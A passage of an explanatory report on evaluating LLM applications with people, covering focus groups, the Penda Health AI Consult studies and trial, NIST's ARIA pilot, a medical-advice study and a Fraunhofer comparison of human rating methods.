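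Focus groups are much worse at measuring how common a concern is. If four of the 36 participants object to first names, the 95% confidence interval for the share who object runs from about 4% to 25%. That assumes each person answered independently, but in a discussion, once one person has objected, others may agree out of politeness or because they have only just noticed the problem.

Recruits are also not a random sample. Bhagat and colleagues held groups with nine people, who all came from one academic institution and had an average age of about 25. If the insurer recruited through a Polish church, it would probably hear more about religious wording than it would from a random sample of customers.

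The insurer could use the discussion to write a survey question, then send it to a random sample of Polish-speaking customers. If 400 customers replied and 10% objected to being addressed by their first names, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. A concern shared by few customers could still be important, because a bad letter may harm those customers most.

### Who speaks, who is paid and who decides

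One confident speaker can take over a discussion. *Assessing subclinical psychopathological and personality traits in a small-scale subsistence society* used 58 groups and separated generations where possible, because older people often dominated. Gadiraju and colleagues kept groups small, partly to discourage participants from simply agreeing with each other. A team can also have people write down their views before they talk, as Ochieng and colleagues did, and then see whose opinion changed.

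However, separating people may hide conflicts between their needs. Gadiraju and colleagues held some groups with only blind or only deaf people, and acknowledge that mixed groups might have revealed such conflicts.

Participants may also be too polite to criticise a product in front of the company that makes it. Indirect questions can help. In the 58 groups, direct questions about mental health often got little response, but asking when and why people visited local healers led to long discussions. The invented insurer's moderator could ask how a participant's mother would react to a letter, rather than whether it is rude.

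A more serious objection is that a handful of people can't speak for a whole culture. Ochieng and colleagues accept this and recommend further reviews with people who differ in age, religion, class and region. Studies often make the problem worse by using country as a stand-in for culture, a practice that *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) describes as common in language research. The same caution applies to disability. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) collected separate judgements from disabled people in the US and India.

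*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) warns that people could misread findings about a group as rules for how to treat its members. If the insurer told its application that Polish people like formal letters, the application would annoy those who don't. Letting each customer choose a form of address would avoid this. The paper also gives a reason not to save money by having an LLM play the participants. The models it tested gave nearly uniform answers that misrepresented even European Americans, whom researchers have studied extensively.

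Payment varied widely. Gadiraju and colleagues paid $450 for about three hours, partly because participants might see distressing replies. The women in the Lahore workshops received refreshments worth about 30 cents. Low pay keeps out people who can't afford to give up an afternoon, which may include those the team most needs to hear from. The five Indian health organisations received nothing. Hamna and colleagues say that such organisations were willing to help but short of time, so the researchers interviewed them only briefly and paid individual community members to write and grade the questions.

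Participants can be well paid and still have no influence. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that software can't solve this, because a community also needs the standing to act on what it finds. The Lahore project gave the women some influence, since their comments changed the chatbot's platform, language and content, but the researchers still made the decisions. The invented insurer could tell participants beforehand which decisions are still open, such as forms of address and the wording of refusals. Afterwards, it could send them a list of their suggestions with what it changed, what it didn't, and why.

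## Studies that applied several methods to one system

A focus group might object to letters that the invented insurer's graders had passed. When two methods give different results for the same application, one may be wrong, or they may have measured different things or involved different people. A few research teams have used several methods on the same system, and their results help distinguish between these explanations.

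### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with about three years of medical training. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. Each time the officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medications, the model checks the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow means a moderate concern that the officer can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and appears as a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge but can do so without changing the decision.

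Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a rollout from January to April 2025, in which Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The paper counts 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. For a case review, 108 physicians graded the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits on a five-point scale, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A grade of 1 or 2 counted as an error. These are the results after the first month:

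| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

The percentages are relative. In absolute terms, calculated from the paper's figures, the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, and a diagnostic error in about 35% without it and 29% with it.

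The physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to add missing details, and by the end of the study the median note was 600 characters long for clinicians with the tool and 490 for those without it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fuller records of the same care, especially in history-taking, where the effect was largest. The physicians also found fewer wrong medications, which longer notes don't explain as easily.

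Two physicians graded 1,387 of the visits and agreed only weakly on whether there was an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). They didn't know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreements were more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one. The measured effect was larger with LLM judges. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% with GPT-4.1 as the judge and by 19.1% with o3. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because AI Consult is also an LLM that assesses notes, so clinicians who learned to meet its criteria would also meet those of a similar judge.

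### Alerts that clinicians left in red

Penda's managers tracked how often a visit ended with at least one red alert unresolved, which they called the "left in red" rate. This is similar to an override rate. For comparison, AI Consult also ran silently for the clinicians who didn't have access to it and recorded the alerts it would have shown them.

At first, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had changed little. Some alerts arrived too late because the software was slow, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda sped up the software, chose a colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their rates compared with everyone else's. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

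The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4.3% in the first month, which could easily have been due to chance, to 12.7% afterwards. Coaching probably helped, but Penda didn't randomise it, and clinicians had also had more practice by then. Even with coaching, the clinicians who left the most alerts in red improved only temporarily.

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first response was a red alert also fell over time, from 45% to 35%, while the share in the other group stayed between 45% and 50%. The clinicians with the tool may have learned to give better care, or they may only have learned what to write in a note to avoid an alert.

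A lower left-in-red rate is an improvement only if the alerts are right. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green, which supports the treatment alerts. For tests, the error rates were similar across colours (29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green). Penda therefore had good reason to press clinicians about treatment alerts, but no evidence that resolving test alerts would reduce errors.

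### The randomised trial of patients' health

Patients in the rollout study also reported how they felt eight days later. Among those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% said they weren't better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain the difference, and Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of visits. Patients were also a poor guide to the quality of treatment. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). User approval was similarly misleading for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

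A more rigorous test of AI Consult's effect on patients' health began four days after the rollout study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial, which assigned each clinical officer's patients as a group. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda facilities, and 52 of the 103 officers had AI Consult.

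The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted. Neither group knew which patients' clinicians had the tool.

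Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the facility and the clinician, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial therefore didn't show that AI Consult reduced treatment failure. In absolute terms, the interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

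The raw rates slightly favour the group without the tool, while the adjusted result favours the group with it. This can happen because the groups were spread unevenly across facilities. At one facility, 90 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without; at another, the numbers were 1,088 and 401. If some facilities have more treatment failures than others, the raw rates partly reflect differences between facilities. The adjustment is sensible, but a result that changes direction with the method of analysis is weak evidence of a benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", but that is the decrease in the adjusted odds, and the actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

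Across all the facilities, 27 patients went into hospital and 6 died. Reviewers concluded that AI Consult had caused none of these events. Among the patients the researchers compared, 14 with the tool and 17 without it were hospitalised or died. But even if the reviewers were right every time, finding no harm in 4,693 patients means the true rate of harm could still be about one in 1,600. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 250 patients. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe but also say the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

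The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, much as in override backtesting. It considered 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Automation bias could lead clinicians to follow the bad advice in that 4.2%. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored 23.2%.

Yet the panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. The clinicians ignored only 232 alerts, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed the advice at least in part. Counting partial compliance as acceptance would have given an acceptance rate of 77% and hidden most of the unjustified decisions.

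### Why the two Penda studies seem to disagree

One study reported fewer errors and the other reported no significant benefit to patients, but their results agree on the outcomes that both measured. In the trial, the panel graded the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds that a note earned a better grade were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Both studies found better notes, but neither found a significant difference in patients' health.

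One explanation is that most errors physicians find in notes don't make a patient visibly worse within two weeks. The physicians in the first study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, while only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Some benefits also take longer to appear. A clinical officer told Michigan Public that AI Consult had prompted her to check the heart of a baby who seemed to have a cold, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed it, the baby might well have seemed fine 14 days later.

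The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Its designers planned for a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. If failures instead fell by 13%, like treatment errors in the first study, the rate would drop from 2% to about 1.75%. By the rule for live tests, detecting that would take

16 × 0.01875 × 0.98125 ÷ 0.0025² ≈ 47,000 patients per group.

The trial's designers multiplied their sample size by 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, which brought the total to about 140,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of 139,000. The trial's result is therefore compatible with patients benefiting from all of the improvement in treatment or from none of it.

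The tool may have improved clinicians' notes more than their care of patients. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, counting no antibiotics as correct when none were needed. The tool also made no clear difference to how often clinicians started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. These comparisons involve few patients and have wide uncertainty intervals, but they reflect what clinicians did more directly than grades for their notes do.

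Penda has only a little over 100 clinicians, so many of them probably took part in both studies. Some clinicians in the trial's control group may therefore have already learned from the tool, which would make the groups more alike.

Penda and OpenAI ran the first study, and OpenAI paid for it, selected the physicians who graded the notes, and took part in the analysis. The trial received money from the Gates Foundation, and its researchers came mainly from the KEMRI-Wellcome research programme in Kenya, the non-profit PATH and the University of Birmingham. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

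OpenAI's involvement is unlikely to explain the first study's main result, since the trial also found better notes. But its involvement may have affected what the paper emphasises. The abstract reports that errors fell and that clinicians praised the tool, but leaves out the patients' results.

Graders could likewise prefer the invented insurer's new letters while the complaint rate hardly changes. Before concluding that either result is wrong, the insurer should calculate whether its test was large enough to detect the change in complaints that better letters could plausibly cause.

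### Three kinds of test in NIST's ARIA pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil et al., 2025) describes how NIST ran three kinds of test on seven applications from five organisations. The applications discussed TV series without revealing the plot, planned meals around a user's diet, or planned trips.

In model testing, NIST sent each application a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make an application break its rules, for example by revealing the end of a series, which stood in for leaking private information. Any adult living in the US could join, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. In field testing, people used the application for its ordinary purpose. Annotators graded conversations from all three tests, and the red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires.

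Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, combined the answers into risk scores for three of the applications, from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The trip planner and the TV guide did best on the fixed prompts, but the meal planner did far worse on them than it did with people. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users of the meal planner may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that the application may have handled single automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use.

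The annotators' scores help to choose between these explanations. They gave the meal planner 6.30 in model testing but only 3.56 for the field testers' conversations. The field testers gave it 2.03, so they were more lenient than the annotators, but that accounts for less than half of the gap between 6.30 and 2.03.

The prompts are a more likely cause. The eight that NIST (2025) lists for the meal planner are all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. One is a request for them "the more raw, the better". Another is a question about whether cheese should have been among the ingredients, which makes little sense without an earlier answer. An application could do badly on these prompts and still plan most meals well, so the 6.30 is weak evidence about ordinary use. The 6.30 also became the meal planner's overall score, because the researchers took the highest of the three test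 scores.

Field testers judged the TV guide more harshly than the annotators did (5.00 against 3.58). They rated it poorly for helpfulness and completeness but reported no spoilers. The guide may have avoided spoilers by leaving out things users wanted to know.

All of these differences could be partly chance. The results come from 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated conversations, and the scores have no confidence intervals. On at least one question, the applications also scored almost the same. When annotators graded how much low-value information the answers contained, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming and either 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank the applications. The pilot's design is more useful than its scores, because annotators answered some of the same questions about every kind of test, which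 made it possible to check whether the users' leniency explained the gap.

### Medical advice with and without users

The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues tested the same three models alone and with members of the public. The models' results alone and in conversation differed for every model:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
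| Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Command R+ was the weakest of the three models at naming conditions on its own but mentioned relevant ones most often in conversation, although the margins of error, about six percentage points, overlap. A company that chose its model from the first row might therefore have missed the best one for its users.

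Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers named a relevant condition. Fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action, about the same share as in the control group. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was mentioned fell by about 26 percentage points from the models' solo answers to the conversations, and by at least another 34 points from the conversations to the participants' final answers.

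Missing information explains part of the first loss. In the researchers' close reading, 16 participants began with an incomplete description, and only 7 of them mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully answer. The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. Another recommended part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation, although the participants lived in the UK.

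The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were relevant, so the second loss cannot be blamed only on people ignoring good advice. Of the conditions that participants listed in their answers, 38.7% were relevant. Participants were therefore only slightly better than the models at separating good suggestions from bad ones, and they had little to help them choose. An application that explained which symptoms pointed to which condition might reduce this loss, and one that asked more questions might reduce the first.

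Nature Asia (2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that current LLMs aren't ready for direct patient care. This is fair for the three models they tested, but not for newer ones.

GPT-4o also powered AI Consult, which improved clinicians' notes. The two results are compatible because the users and the products were so different. Clinical officers know which symptoms to record and have the training to judge AI Consult's advice, and the tool reads their notes without being prompted.

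### Six ways of judging the same texts

*Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, by Popp, Keck and colleagues at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits, applied six evaluation methods to the same texts. Twenty people judged eight answers from four models, with five people using each of four methods. One group rated every answer on a five-point scale, another chose the best and worst of four answers, a third compared answers side by side, and a fourth said whether each answer met a list of criteria. The other two methods were optional written comments and interviews with all 20 people.

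The researchers measured how long each session took, then estimated how many people a full comparison of the four models would need and what it would cost at €12 an hour:

| Method | Minutes per person | People needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Best and worst of four | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Criteria met or not | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Side-by-side comparison | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

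The low cost of the five-point rating depends mostly on how few people it needs, a number estimated from only five people per method. The session times are more reliable, but they don't apply to every comparison. Eight answers make 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs, and participants found comparing them so repetitive that some began to skim. If the invented insurer compared two versions of a letter, each claim would have only one pair, so side-by-side comparison would lose much of this disadvantage.

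All four methods put GPT-4 first and Mistral last, but the order of the two models between them varied. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.33 between the best-and-worst method and the criteria method, but it lists the four models in the same order for both, which should give a correlation of 1.

The validity check is also partly circular. The researchers chose each model's worst answer by its low similarity to a reference text, then tested the methods by whether people's judgements matched similarity to that same text. Any method that let people recognise a very bad answer would probably have passed.

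Popp and colleagues say that five people per method are too few for meaningful comparisons between models. With so few people, it is also hard to tell whether the methods' results really differ, so the study doesn't support choosing one method over another.

The interviews were more informative. Nine of the 20 participants found it hard to judge whether a text was "honest", partly because they couldn't know what a model intended. Many also didn't know whether to judge how well an answer matched the source or how well it addressed the question. Participants seldom wrote these difficulties down unless someone reminded them. Watching a few people grade and asking what confuses them is an easy way to find faults in the instructions before a larger study.

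### Where the methods agreed and where they didn't

| Study | What each method found | Did they agree? | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda: notes | Physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors (Korom and colleagues); a separate panel also rated treatment plans higher (Agweyu and colleagues) | Yes | Same question, same tool, mostly the same clinics |
| Penda: notes and patients | Notes improved in both studies; patients' health didn't change significantly in either | Unclear | Different outcome, and chance because treatment failures are rare |
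| Penda: red alerts | Clinicians followed 77% of alerts at least partly; the panel judged 72% of their decisions unjustified | No | Different question: whether clinicians acted, or whether they acted well |
| ARIA: meal planner | Risk of 6.30 with fixed prompts, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing (Greenberg and colleagues) | No | Different question, since all the fixed prompts concerned one meal; perhaps also chance |
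| ARIA: TV guide | In field testing, users scored the risk at 5.00 and annotators at 3.58 | Partly | Different question: whether it helped the user, or whether it followed its rules; perhaps also chance |
| Medical advice | Models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases; people using them did so in fewer than 34.5% (Bean and colleagues) | No | Different population: real users left out symptoms and couldn't tell good suggestions from bad |
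| Fraunhofer | Four methods put the same models first and last but varied on the middle two (Popp and colleagues) | Mostly | Chance, with five people per method |
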